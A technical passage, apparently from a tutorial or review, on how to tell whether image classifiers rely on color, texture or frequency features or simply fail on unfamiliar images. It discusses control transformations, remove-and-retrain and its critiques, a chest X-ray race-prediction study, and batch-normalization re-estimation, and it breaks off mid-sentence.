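Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) on a task with sixteen broad categories, using data from 82,880 human trials. Three of the twelve distortions had only one altered version: grayscale, opponent colors (each color replaced by its opposite at the same brightness) and power equalization (every image given the same average mix of spatial frequencies). Rotation had four angles. The other eight varied in strength: contrast reduction, uniform noise, low-pass and high-pass filters, phase noise (which randomly shifts the waves that make up an image) and three "eidolon" distortions, which jumble an image's local structure.

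People and networks did about equally well with grayscale and opponent colors. People had a small advantage with low contrast, power equalization and phase noise, and a larger one with the other seven transformations.

Their wrong answers differed too. Geirhos and colleagues measured how evenly the answers were spread over the categories, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers that name category k. Answers spread evenly over sixteen categories have an entropy of 4 bits, and always giving the same answer has an entropy of zero. A network that says "bottle" 90% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly has an entropy of about 0.9 bits. As the images got harder, people's answers stayed close to evenly spread, while all three networks increasingly favored a few categories. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time. Under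 phase noise, it favored "dog" and "bird".

A tester needs to measure both accuracy and the entropy of the network's answers. On a test with equally many images in each of 16 categories, a network that always says "bottle" is right 6.25% of the time, the same as one that guesses at random. Entropy distinguishes those two, but not random guessing from perfect classification, which both give 4 bits.

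The collapse onto "bottle" looks like fragility because people did much better on the noisy images, so usable evidence remained, yet the network's answer barely depended on which object was shown. But a network that relies on fine texture might do the same, because the noise covers the real texture with a new one that may look more like glass than fur. A classifier with no evidence might also default to the most common training class. Geirhos and colleagues found that class frequencies did not fully explain which classes the network over-predicted, and that these classes changed from one distortion to another. These findings make a specific reaction to each distortion more likely, but they don't show whether texture reliance causes it.

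The human advantage in these curves is out of date. *LAION-C* (2025) tested newer models on six synthetic distortions that they had probably never seen in training, each at several strengths. The best models matched or slightly beat people overall. They were far ahead when stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the image, but people still beat every model at the strongest setting of a distortion made of vertical lines. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) also notes that models now outperform people on some of the standard distortions. Because some models can now classify images that people cannot, human failure does not show that a transformation removed the evidence.

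### Choosing a control transformation

As a transformation gets stronger, it tends to remove more of the studied property and also make the images less familiar to the model, so a curve of accuracy against strength for a single transformation cannot separate the two effects. A control transformation preserves the property but makes images about as unfamiliar as the test transformation does. If the control lowers accuracy as much as the test does, the drop is little evidence that the model relies on the property. If the control lowers accuracy much less, reliance is more plausible, provided the two sets of images were equally unfamiliar.

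That condition is difficult to check because there is no agreed measure of how unfamiliar an image is to a model. A common substitute is to match the average change in pixel values. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, using models that take both images and text. They either weakened each band of spatial frequencies or added noise in it, adjusting the strength until every altered image had the same root-mean-square difference from its original. In the two InternVL3 models whose results they show, accuracy fell most when the altered band was one where a separate test had found the models best at detecting faint patterns. They conclude that the differences in accuracy come from frequency content, not the overall amount of distortion.

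Matching transformations by pixel difference only roughly equalizes their strength. They observe that the noise is more noticeable than the filtering at the same pixel difference, and it also hurt the models more. Natural images have most of their energy in low and middle frequencies, so removing a fixed amount of energy may suppress only a small part of a coarse band but most of a fine one.

Noise makes images strange without smoothing them, but uniform noise is a flawed control for blur because it also hides fine detail. It has equal energy at all frequencies, so it swamps fine detail, where photographs have little energy, before it swamps broad areas of light and dark. If an image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 on a 0–255 scale, reducing it to 30% contrast lowers that to 18. The third-strongest noise that Geirhos and colleagues used has a standard deviation of about 52,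 almost three times as much. A model that fails under both blur and noise may fail because both remove the texture it relies on. Noise restricted to low frequencies would leave the texture intact, though it could hide the outline.

### The channel swap

A fixed swap of two color channels is a useful control for grayscale conversion because a second swap restores the original image, so no information is lost. Swapping the red and green weights in the network's first layer, along with any constants that normalize those channels, also cancels the effect of a red-green swap, and the network then scores the same as it did on the original images. A drop in accuracy after the channel swap alone must therefore come from how the network processes the colors, not from lost information.

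This does not make the drop a measure of fragility. When a red tomato is turned green, a network that uses color as it learned to may classify it as a lime. The swap keeps the color information but changes which class it indicates, so it is only a partial control for color reliance.

It is more informative next to the grayscale result:

- If grayscale does much more damage than the swap, color reliance is a weaker explanation, because false colors should also have hurt a model that depends on color. Lost outlines or a specific difficulty with gray images are better candidates.
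- If the swap does much more damage, the model may use color when it is available but manage without it.
- If both do great damage, the wrong answers may help. A misled model should confuse tomatoes with green things, while a model that is merely disrupted has no particular reason to.

Because a red-green swap barely changes yellow, a test that includes bananas should rotate all three channels. Turning (R, G, B) into (G, B, R) changes every color except the grays. Both the swap and the rotation also change brightness, which can create or remove edges. Geirhos and colleagues' opponent colors avoid most of this problem because they reverse color but keep perceived brightness. The operation is also almost perfectly reversible, since only 0.34% of pixel values fell outside the displayable range and were clipped, by a tiny amount on average.

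### Low-pass filters and random masks

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked whether networks learn what objects look like or only the statistics of their training images. They made two filtered versions of each of two datasets of 32 by 32 color images, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs). The low-pass version removed all frequencies beyond a set radius, which kept about 6% of them for SVHN and 37% for CIFAR-10. The random version used masks that removed each frequency with a probability of 10%. Jo and Bengio drew one random mask per color channel and applied the same masks to every image.

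They then trained networks on each version, plus one on all three together, and tested every network on all three versions. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are percentages for their 200-layer network. The gap is the difference between a network's best and worst results.

| Training images | Tested on unfiltered | Tested on low-pass | Tested on random mask | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 94.8 | 76.6 | 88.7 | 18.2 |
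| Low-pass | 93.7 | 92.9 | 82.9 | 10.7 |
| Random mask | 93.5 | 65.8 | 94.1 | 28.3 |
| All three | 94.6 | 92.8 | 93.7 | 1.9 |

On SVHN the pattern was similar but the gaps were smaller, at 6.4 points for the network trained on unfiltered images and 7.9 for the one trained with the random mask. A 92-layer network had almost the same gaps, so depth made little difference.

Jo and Bengio argue that the filtered images still show recognizable objects, so a network that had learned high-level concepts should classify them about as well as the originals. The networks classified them less accurately, so Jo and Bengio conclude that CNNs tend to learn surface statistics. Training on all three versions nearly closed the accuracy gap, but they expect that this only taught the network to tolerate those particular filters.

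The rival explanation is that the networks were unfamiliar with filtered images. Jo and Bengio concede that people have seen a far greater variety of images, which makes the comparison with human vision unfair. They also judged only by eye that the objects were still recognizable. More importantly, failing on blurred images does not show that a network uses fine detail to recognize sharp ones. "Learning surface statistics" could mean that the network treats those statistics as evidence, or that it only works properly when they are present. The experiment supports the claim that at least one of these is true.

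The random mask is a limited control. The network trained on unfiltered images lost 6 points with the mask, which left about 90% of the high frequencies in place, and 18 with the low-pass filter. Some of the low-pass loss may therefore be a general reaction to filtered images. The 12-point difference is not a reliable measure of reliance on fine detail, however, because the two filters are not matched. The random mask removed far fewer frequencies, but some were low ones that carry much of an image's energy, and removing even a few frequencies leaves ripples across the whole image.

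One asymmetry in the table favors feature reliance over distribution-shift fragility. The network trained on low-pass images did slightly better on unfiltered ones, although it had never seen such fine detail, while the network trained on unfiltered images did worse when that detail was removed. If unfamiliarity were equally harmful in both directions, both networks should have done worse. But a network trained without fine detail may have learned filters that barely respond to it, so adding detail may do less harm than removing it.

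### Testing one band at a time

Each stronger low-pass setting removes another frequency band in addition to all the finer ones, so the accuracy curve shows their combined effect. Testing single bands avoids this. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* added noise of several strengths to one band at a time and estimated the strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, which reduces each curve to one threshold. Noise disrupted people most between 28 and 56 cycles per image.

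Splitting frequencies into just "low" and "high" can hide differences between networks by combining bands where those differences go in opposite directions. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for tiny changes to an image that make a network fail, then measured how much those changes use each octave, a band whose top frequency is twice its bottom one. Across eleven kinds of network, the ones that best resisted such changes were more sensitive than the others below 3.5 cycles per image and between 28 and 56, but less sensitive between 7 and 14 and between 56 and 112.

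Shao and colleagues also note that a Gaussian blur meant to leave only low frequencies can keep some of the middle ones. For training, they preferred phase scrambling, which keeps the energy of the waves in a band but randomizes how they line up. It shifted the networks' sensitivity more precisely than filtering did. In a suppression test, phase scrambling would avoid leaving a band empty, but the scrambled waves add clutter, which could also cause errors.

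Another approach reverses the test and keeps only the frequencies that seem to matter. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for a small set of frequencies for each ImageNet class that let a network recognize its images. With about 22% of the frequencies left, a ResNet-50 recognized more than half of the images in 782 of the 1,000 classes. That number fell to 457 with 13%, 174 with 8% and 33 with 5%. The unfamiliar look of the images is less of a problem when a model succeeds, because it evidently did not prevent recognition. Success shows that those frequencies were enough, but not that the network needs them on ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues say that a network may also use other evidence.

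The search can also find filters that create evidence for a class. For the class "window screen", a ResNet-18 correctly classified 66% of the ordinary photographs but 94% of the filtered ones. The filter may have isolated a mesh pattern that the network relies on, or it may make almost anything look like mesh. To find out which, one can apply the same filter to photographs of other classes and count how often the network predicts "window screen".

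## Training a new model on transformed images

A control transformation is useful only if its images are about as unfamiliar to the model as the test images, which is hard to check. A retraining control avoids that comparison by training and testing a new model on transformed images, so they are as familiar to the new model as ordinary photographs were to the original. If the new model does well, the transformed images still contain enough information for the task.

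*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues for this extra work in a more general setting. People commonly measure how much a model relies on an input by shuffling that input's values among the examples and seeing how much worse the model does. This has the same weakness as a suppression test, because shuffling can create combinations of values that never occur in the data. The alternatives, such as retraining the model or building a second model that fills in plausible values for the shuffled input, all take more computing.

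### Running the control

1. Apply the transformation to all the training images and all the test images.
2. Train a new model on the transformed training images. Use the original model's architecture, number of training images, training length and other settings, and start from new random weights. If the original started from pretrained weights, start from the same ones.
3. Repeat the training several times with different random numbers, on ordinary images as well as transformed ones.
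4. Test every model on both kinds of image, which gives four average accuracies.

The transformation should come after any cropping and resizing. Training programs for ImageNet usually crop a random part of each photograph and enlarge it. If the tester blurs the photographs first, enlarging a crop to twice its size also doubles the width of the blur, so the new model trains on stronger blurs than those in the test images. Hooker and colleagues avoided this by cropping and resizing the training images in the same way as the test images before removing any pixels.

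Random operations need to be redrawn for each image. If a patch shuffle always moves the squares to the same places, a new model can learn the new arrangement. This is especially easy for a ViT with learned position embeddings if its patches line up with the shuffled squares. Recovered accuracy would then show that the shuffle was reversible, not that a model can do the task without global shape.

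Keeping the original settings makes the comparison consistent, but it can put the new model at a disadvantage. Hooker and colleagues tuned the settings for each of their datasets and then used them for every altered version. Settings that suit ordinary photographs may be wrong for transformed ones, especially if the transformation makes the images more varied, and the new model will then do worse than it could. One sign of this is poor accuracy on the new model's own training images. In that case it is worth training for longer or trying other learning rates, and reporting both results.

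Repeated training shows how much of a difference is due to chance. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting, and in the case described below their accuracies varied by only about 0.13 points. Hase and colleagues' argument suggests that retrained copies of the original model may vary far more on transformed images, so the tester should measure the drop in accuracy for several copies.

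### Splitting the drop

The new model's accuracy divides the original model's drop into two parts:

total drop = (original on ordinary − new on transformed) + (new on transformed − original on transformed)

The first bracket is the lasting loss, which remains after retraining. The second is the recovered loss. The formula holds regardless of what caused the drop, because it only adds and subtracts the same accuracy.

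In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with Stylized-ImageNet, where the brush strokes of random paintings replace each photograph's texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on photographs and 16.4% on stylized images. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images reached 79.0% on stylized images. The split is therefore:

92.9 − 16.4 = (92.9 − 79.0) + (79.0 − 16.4) = 13.9 + 62.6 = 76.5 points

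Hooker and colleagues picked 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image at random and replaced them with the average color. The top-1 accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%:

76.68 − 0.5 = (76.68 − 63.53) + (63.53 − 0.5) = 13.15 + 63.03 = 76.18 points

Retraining recovered more than four fifths of the drop in both experiments. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the first experiment allowed five answers per image and the second only one. But the second experiment shows that accuracy without retraining may reveal little about the images. The original network scored 0.5%, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, although the remaining pixels were enough for a new network to classify most of the images correctly.

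The same split applies to Jo and Bengio's low-pass version of CIFAR-10. Their 200-layer network lost 18.2 points on the filtered images, and retraining on those images recovered 16.3, leaving a lasting loss of 1.9. The network could therefore learn this task almost as well without the fine detail that the filter removed.

The lasting loss also depends on the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets, which can use only small patches of an image, in the same way as the ResNet-50. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent and the two parts of the drop in percentage points.

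| Network | Photographs → photographs | Photographs → stylized | Stylized → stylized | Stylized → photographs | Lasting loss | Recovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 | 13.9 | 62.6 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 | 37.5 | 44.7 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 51.0 | 26.8 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 60.0 | 8.6 |

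(The arrows run from the training images to the test images.)

The lasting loss ranges from 13.9 to 60.0 points across four networks given the same stylized images. It therefore measures what a network with a particular architecture and training method could not learn from the images. A different architecture might recover more, so a lasting loss does not prove that the information is gone.

The "stylized → photographs" column, which is not part of the split, shows the same kind of asymmetry as Jo and Bengio's low-pass results. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images did better on ordinary photographs, which it had not been trained on, than on new stylized images, while the one trained on photographs did very badly on stylized images. This favors the explanation that the photograph-trained network relied on texture, which stylization replaces, while the other had learned to use shape, which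 both sets contain. It doesn't prove that explanation, because training on thousands of painting styles may also make a network tolerant of unusual images in general, and ordinary photographs may be easier to classify.

### What the new model may have learned instead

Recovered accuracy shows that the transformed images retain enough information to learn the task, but not that the original model used that information, because the new model may have learned a substitute. If a flower classifier recognizes daffodils only by their yellow, a new one trained on gray photographs could learn their trumpet shape instead and recover all the lost accuracy.

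Training on transformed images can change which features a network relies on, as Geirhos and colleagues found with two ResNet-50s. When the networks' answers on cue-conflict images matched either the shape or the texture, the one trained on photographs chose the shape 22% of the time, compared with 81% for the one trained on stylized images. The second network's success on stylized images is therefore a poor guide to how the first one recognized photographs.

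Hooker and colleagues' artificial data make the problem exact, although they used the data to argue for retraining. Each example is a list of 16 numbers:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The task is to tell whether z, a hidden random number, is positive. The list a is zero except in its first four places, so only the first four inputs depend on z. The random number η is noise that all the inputs share, in proportions set by the list d. Each input also has its own small noise, ε/10. All the random numbers come from a standard normal distribution, so the shared noise is about ten times as strong as the signal.

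Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to these data by least squares, then removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 "uninformative" ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they had removed 75% of the inputs and began removing the informative ones. They conclude that the test without retraining is misleading because it makes a completely wrong ranking of the inputs look good.

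That is correct if the question is which inputs carry information about the answer by themselves. But the first model really does use the other 12. They reveal the shared noise, and the model subtracts it. A version with three inputs shows how this works:

x₁ = 2z/10 + η + ε₁/10

x₂ = z/10 + η + ε₂/10

x₃ = η + ε₃/10

The third input, x₃, does not depend on z. But the least-squares model for these data is almost exactly x₁ − x₃, because the subtraction cancels η and leaves 2z/10 plus a little noise. This model is right about 80% of the time. If x₃ is replaced with its average, which is zero, the model's output depends only on x₁, where the shared noise is much larger than the signal, and accuracy drops to about 56%. A new model trained without x₃ can use x₁ − x₂ instead. This also cancels η but leaves only z/10, so the new model is right about 70% of the time.

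The 24-point drop splits into a lasting loss of 10 points and a recovered loss of 14, but all of it occurred because the original model relied on x₃ to cancel the noise and x₃ was gone. Treating the recovered loss as distribution-shift fragility would therefore misattribute 14 points. The error would be larger with Hooker and colleagues' 16 inputs, because the four informative inputs can cancel the shared noise among themselves. For lists a and d of typical size, a retrained model would be right about 83% of the time with those four inputs and 85% with all 16, so nearly the whole drop would count as recovered.

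An image classifier that diagnoses skin lesions might compare the color of the lesion with the healthy skin around it to correct for the tint of the lamp. The healthy skin can't be used to diagnose the lesion by itself, but covering it would lower the model's accuracy by removing information the model uses. A new model trained on the covered images might learn to use the lesion's outline instead.

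An accuracy loss that persists after retraining is also harder to interpret than it seems. Hooker and colleagues argue that such a loss very likely means the original model used the removed inputs. This is reasonable, because if all the evidence the original model used had survived, the new model could have learned to use it too and should have done about as well.

This argument assumes that the new model learns equally well from the transformed images, but it may not. A property can also help a model learn without being needed afterward. For example, color might help a network learn early in training which part of a photograph is the flower, even if the trained network could find the flower without it. Some of the lasting drop in performance may also come from other information that the transformation removed, such as a berry's outline. A lasting drop shows that the transformation removed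 something the new model could not easily replace. Often this will be information carried by the property, but the original model may not have used it.

### Filtered X-rays and racial identity

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) used retraining to look for information in chest X-rays that people cannot see. The study trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. The peer-reviewed version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), reports the same main finding.

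They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen Black patient's X-ray higher for "Black" than a randomly chosen X-ray of a patient who isn't Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On one public collection of chest X-rays, a DenseNet-121, a type of CNN, had an AUC of 0.944 for Asian patients, 0.940 for Black patients and 0.933 for White patients.

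To locate this information in the images, they filtered the X-rays in several ways, then trained and tested networks on each filtered version. A low-pass filter kept only the spatial frequencies inside a circle centered on the lowest frequency, and a high-pass filter removed those frequencies. With low-pass filtering, the AUC stayed high until the circle's diameter shrank to about 10, when the images were visibly very degraded. With high-pass filtering, it remained high for diameters up to about 100, where the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays.

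The preprint also gives results for filters that kept or removed a single band, meaning the frequencies between two circles. The AUCs in the table are for White patients.

| Diameters of the two circles | Only this band kept | Only this band removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25 and 50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50 and 75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75 and 100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100 and 125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
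| 125 and 150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 10 and 150 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Each narrow band alone is enough to predict well above chance, and removing any one makes almost no difference. The information is also spread across the image. When Banerjee and colleagues cut the X-rays into nine parts and trained networks with one part blacked out, the AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever part was missing. Networks given only one part from the top row reached 0.87 or 0.88.

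These results concern the information in the X-rays, because each figure comes from a network trained on the corresponding altered images. A network trained on complete X-rays might use all the frequency bands or only the coarsest, and the table would be the same. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that features relevant to racial identity are present throughout the frequency spectrum, which is a claim about the images and fits the evidence. They also describe the experiments as an investigation of the mechanism by which models recognize race, but investigating that would require testing the original networks.

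In one of their experiments, they blurred only the test X-rays and didn't retrain the network. The AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.64 according to a table in the preprint, or between 0.64 and 0.72 according to the text. The original network did much worse on blurred images, even though new networks could learn from strongly low-pass-filtered ones. Blurring and the low-pass filters are different operations, so these figures don't properly separate feature reliance from distribution-shift fragility. But they do show that a retrained network's success can hide a large failure in the original.

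However, retraining was the right test for the study's practical concern. One proposal for making medical AI fairer is to remove the signs of race from the images, which would work only if a new model could not find other signs in what remained. Networks could learn to predict race from almost every filtered version, so Gichoya and colleagues have good reason to doubt that filtering would solve the problem.

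### Objections to remove-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues designed remove and retrain (ROAR) to compare attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a model's answer. They removed the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest in each image, trained new networks on the altered images and measured how far accuracy fell. If the method is good, removing those pixels should cause a large fall. Three common methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

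Other researchers have since questioned whether the attribution methods or ROAR itself is at fault. Some of their objections also apply to tests of color, texture and shape. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests of its kind because it explicitly controls for distribution shift, though training so many networks takes a lot of compute.

An image often contains the same evidence in several places. Accuracy after retraining may not fall until the last copy is removed, even if the original model depended on a copy that was removed early. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing more and more of the image, since a sudden fall in accuracy would reveal a set of redundant inputs, but this does not show which copy the original model used.

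The arrangement of the missing pixels matters as much as their number. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a bird dataset and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. With 90% of each image missing, the accuracies were 62% and 5%, respectively. When the missing pixels are scattered, each usually has a surviving neighbor of nearly the same color, whereas a large rectangle can cover the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues' 63.53% therefore does not show that nine tenths of the information in a photograph is unnecessary.

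Color and shape can be redundant in the same way. If every lemon in a dataset is yellow and has pointed ends, a new model can learn to recognize lemons from either property alone. Retraining on gray images or on images with distorted shapes would then recover all the lost accuracy, so neither result would show which property the original model used.

**Information in the mask.** The pattern of missing pixels can reveal the correct label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a model that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so ROAR removes it. The new model can then get the right answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy does not fall, so the attribution method scores badly even though it marked the correct pixels.

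Rong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone, which show where the missing pixels were but not what any pixel looked like. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images. To make the holes harder to detect, they fill each one with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels plus a little noise. The rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining then largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were (1 would mean identical rankings). They conclude that retraining is unnecessary. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to about half a minute.

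This conclusion does not apply to tests of color or texture reliance. A suppression test depends on the accuracies themselves, and two procedures can rank eight methods in nearly the same order even if the accuracies they produce differ greatly. Filling small holes also does not make a gray or stylized image resemble the training images.

Most suppression tests avoid the mask problem. Grayscale conversion and blurring apply the same formula to every image, so they leave no class-specific pattern. The problem returns if the operation depends on the class. For example, Wang and colleagues searched for a separate frequency filter for each ImageNet class. A new model trained on images filtered this way could learn to recognize the filter instead of the object.

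**Scores can improve without better information.** Song and colleagues' main objection uses the data processing inequality, which implies that altering a message without access to its source cannot add information about the source. Blurring an attribution map therefore cannot make it more informative about the model. If ROAR measured how well a map reflects the model, blurring should not systematically improve the score.

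Smoothing a map usually improved its score, meaning that accuracy after retraining was lower. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three amounts of removal, a Gaussian blur did this in 76 of 81 comparisons and another smoothing operation in 74. With Rong and colleagues' way of filling in the removed pixels, the counts were 78 and 76. Many of the differences were small and the comparisons are not independent, but the direction is consistent. This is probably because a blurred map marks compact regions, and removing a compact region destroys more of the object than removing scattered pixels does.

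An example from Song and colleagues shows that an attribution map can score better even if it contains no information about the model. Each image has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the label is the color of the first. One map marks whichever pixel the model identifies as important. Another always marks the first pixel, regardless of the model. The second map scores better because removing the first pixel always removes the information about the label.

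Song and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon ROAR, but they recommend reporting how smooth each map is along with its score. A baseline that removes randomly placed regions of the same size and shape would also help, by showing how much of the loss of accuracy comes from removing any such region. More generally, a larger lasting loss in a suppression test may reflect a more destructive operation rather than a more important property.

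In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out that ROAR's result depends on how the images are represented as numbers. Suppose two images differ slightly in a hundred pixels, and any one of those differences is enough to tell them apart. ROAR has to remove all hundred pixels before a new model fails. If a different representation captured the whole difference in one number, removing that number would be enough. Park and colleagues also object that a pixel keeps all its information until it is completely removed.

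One proposal is to move each image gradually away from the feature found by an attribution method, then use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to make the result look natural again. This adds a second model with its own biases, which may restore evidence that the first step removed. The proposal's image experiments also used only small pictures, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Blurs and frequency filters already avoid part of the problem, because they don't delete individual pixels and the tester can strengthen them gradually. It still matters whether an image is described by its pixels or its frequencies, since removing a tenth of one is very different from removing a tenth of the other.

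The most basic objection to retraining, which the artificial data illustrate, is that it measures what a new model can learn from the altered images, while an attribution method describes what the original model learned. Hooker and colleagues accept that the two models are different. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference explains some of ROAR's surprising results. A trained model may ignore useful evidence, and an accurate attribution will rank that evidence low. The evidence then stays in the image, and the new model learns to use it.

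Cai and colleagues identify one common source of such leftovers. Attribution methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. A patch of fur on a cat might get a negative score because it is even more typical of dogs. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so the patch stays, and a new model can learn that it also suggests "cat". In one of their examples, removing the 90% of features with the largest scores, positive or negative, left the retrained model 6% less accurate than random removal did, while ROAR's usual order left it more accurate than random removal did.

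Their preferred solution is to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and see how well a model can do. This tests only whether an attribution method found enough evidence for the task, not whether it found all of it. Hooker and colleagues had tried the same reversal, but it barely distinguished one method from another. The equivalent for a suppression test would be to train a new model on images that keep only color or only texture. Success would again show that the images contain useful information of that kind, but not whether the original model used it.

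Two refinements therefore keep more of the original model. Cai and colleagues retrain only its final layer, which turns the features it has already learned into class labels. They use a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the usual passes through them, which makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) continue training a copy of the original model on images with random parts missing. They then use this single copy to judge every attribution method. Because the training masks are random, they carry no information about the class.

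## Adapting the original model without relearning its features

A retrained model learns all its filters again, so it can succeed by using different evidence from the original. Light adaptation limits this by keeping the original filters and adjusting only a few parameters or statistics to suit the transformed images. If accuracy returns, the filters must still have responded to something useful in those images, even though the unadapted model gave wrong answers.

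Three common methods adapt a model without relearning its features. The mildest recomputes the averages the model uses to normalize its filters' responses, which requires no labels. A stronger method uses labeled images to adjust how much each normalized response counts. The third replaces the model's last layer with a new linear classifier, also trained on labeled images. Training on labels can teach the adapted model to use evidence that the original model ignored.

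### How normalization can silence a channel

A channel is the grid of responses that one filter produces across an image. Most CNNs use batch normalization, which changes each response in a channel as follows:

output = scale × (response − mean) / SD + shift

The model stores the mean and standard deviation (SD) of that channel's responses to the training images, and it learns the scale and shift. In most CNNs, the next step replaces negative outputs with zero.

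Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 and an SD of 2 on sharp photographs, with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. A dog's ear produces a response of 8, so the output is (8 − 4) / 2 = 2. If a blur cuts every response to a quarter, the ear produces 2 and the output is (2 − 4) / 2 = −1, which becomes zero. A positive output now requires a blurred response above 4, which means a response above 16 on the sharp image, more than six SDs above the mean. The channel therefore outputs zero almost everywhere, although its responses before normalization still distinguish the ear from the lawn.

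On the blurred images, the channel has a mean of 1 and an SD of 0.5. With these values in the formula, the ear's output is (2 − 1) / 0.5 = 2, as before. This repair would fail if the blur had made the ear and the lawn produce the same response, because no choice of mean and SD could then separate them.

### Re-estimating the statistics without labels

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five strengths to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They replaced a ResNet-50's stored means and SDs with values from the corrupted images, one corruption and strength at a time. This raised average top-1 accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 standard ImageNet models they tried improved. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020)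 independently found that a few corrupted images are enough to recover part of the lost accuracy.

The table gives the ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy in percent, calculated from the error rates Schneider and colleagues report. The last column shows its accuracy on ordinary photographs when the statistics come from corrupted ones. With its own statistics, the network gets about 76% of ordinary photographs right.

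| Corruption | Corrupted images, original statistics | Corrupted images, new statistics | Ordinary photographs, new statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (three kinds) | 26.7 | 41.6 | 6.4 |
| Blur (four kinds) | 35.1 | 44.3 | 42.9 |
| Weather and brightness | 46.1 | 56.2 | 56.3 |
| Contrast, warping, pixelation, compression | 45.6 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 41.9 | 42.6 | 26.0 |

The last column shows how much the wrong statistics alone can reduce accuracy. With the photographs and filters intact, accuracy falls from 76% to 6.4% when the means and SDs come from noisy images.

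Gaussian blur, which many suppression tests use, is the exception in the table. Using its statistics on sharp photographs cuts accuracy to 26.0%, so they clearly differ from the statistics of sharp photographs. But correcting the statistics for blurred images raises accuracy by less than one point, so wrong statistics are not the main reason the network fails on those images. The same correction gained nine points on average for the other four blurs. One of those imitates an out-of-focus lens and looks much like Gaussian blur, so it is unclear why the results differ so much.

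Schneider and colleagues argue that if the corruptions had destroyed the features the model relies on, only a substantial change to its weights could help. The improvement from re-estimation therefore suggests that those features are still present. This reasoning is sound for the accuracy that was recovered. They also suggest that changes in means and variances explain most of the damage, which seems too strong because re-estimation recovered only 11.5 of the roughly 37 points lost, or about 31%.

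Re-estimation is the strictest of the three methods because it restores every channel to its usual mean and spread, regardless of how useful the channel is. Channels that respond to fur are treated the same way as channels that respond to ears. If the model recovers, it can't have done so by learning substitute features.

Even so, recovery does not rule out feature reliance if the transformation only weakened the property. After the partial grayscale conversion at 90% gray, a channel that computes red minus green gives 25 for the red berry and −13 for the dark green leaf, compared with 255 and −130 before. Re-estimation multiplies the difference by about ten, so a network that relied entirely on color could recover almost completely. Full grayscale makes both values zero, which leaves no difference to amplify. The control is therefore most informative when the transformation removes the property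 completely.

A failure to recover is harder to interpret. The model may have relied on what the transformation removed, or the transformation may have changed the responses in ways that a mean and standard deviation don't capture. The shift may also differ from image to image. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the corruptions and strengths together, re-estimation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The same problem arises when each stylized image imitates a different painting, or when a channel shuffle picks a new order for every image. Where possible, the tester should adapt to one fixed setting at a time.

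The images used for re-estimation should come from all the classes in random order. In a batch of nothing but dogs, subtracting the mean would remove part of what dogs have in common. With few images, Schneider and colleagues mix the old and new statistics:

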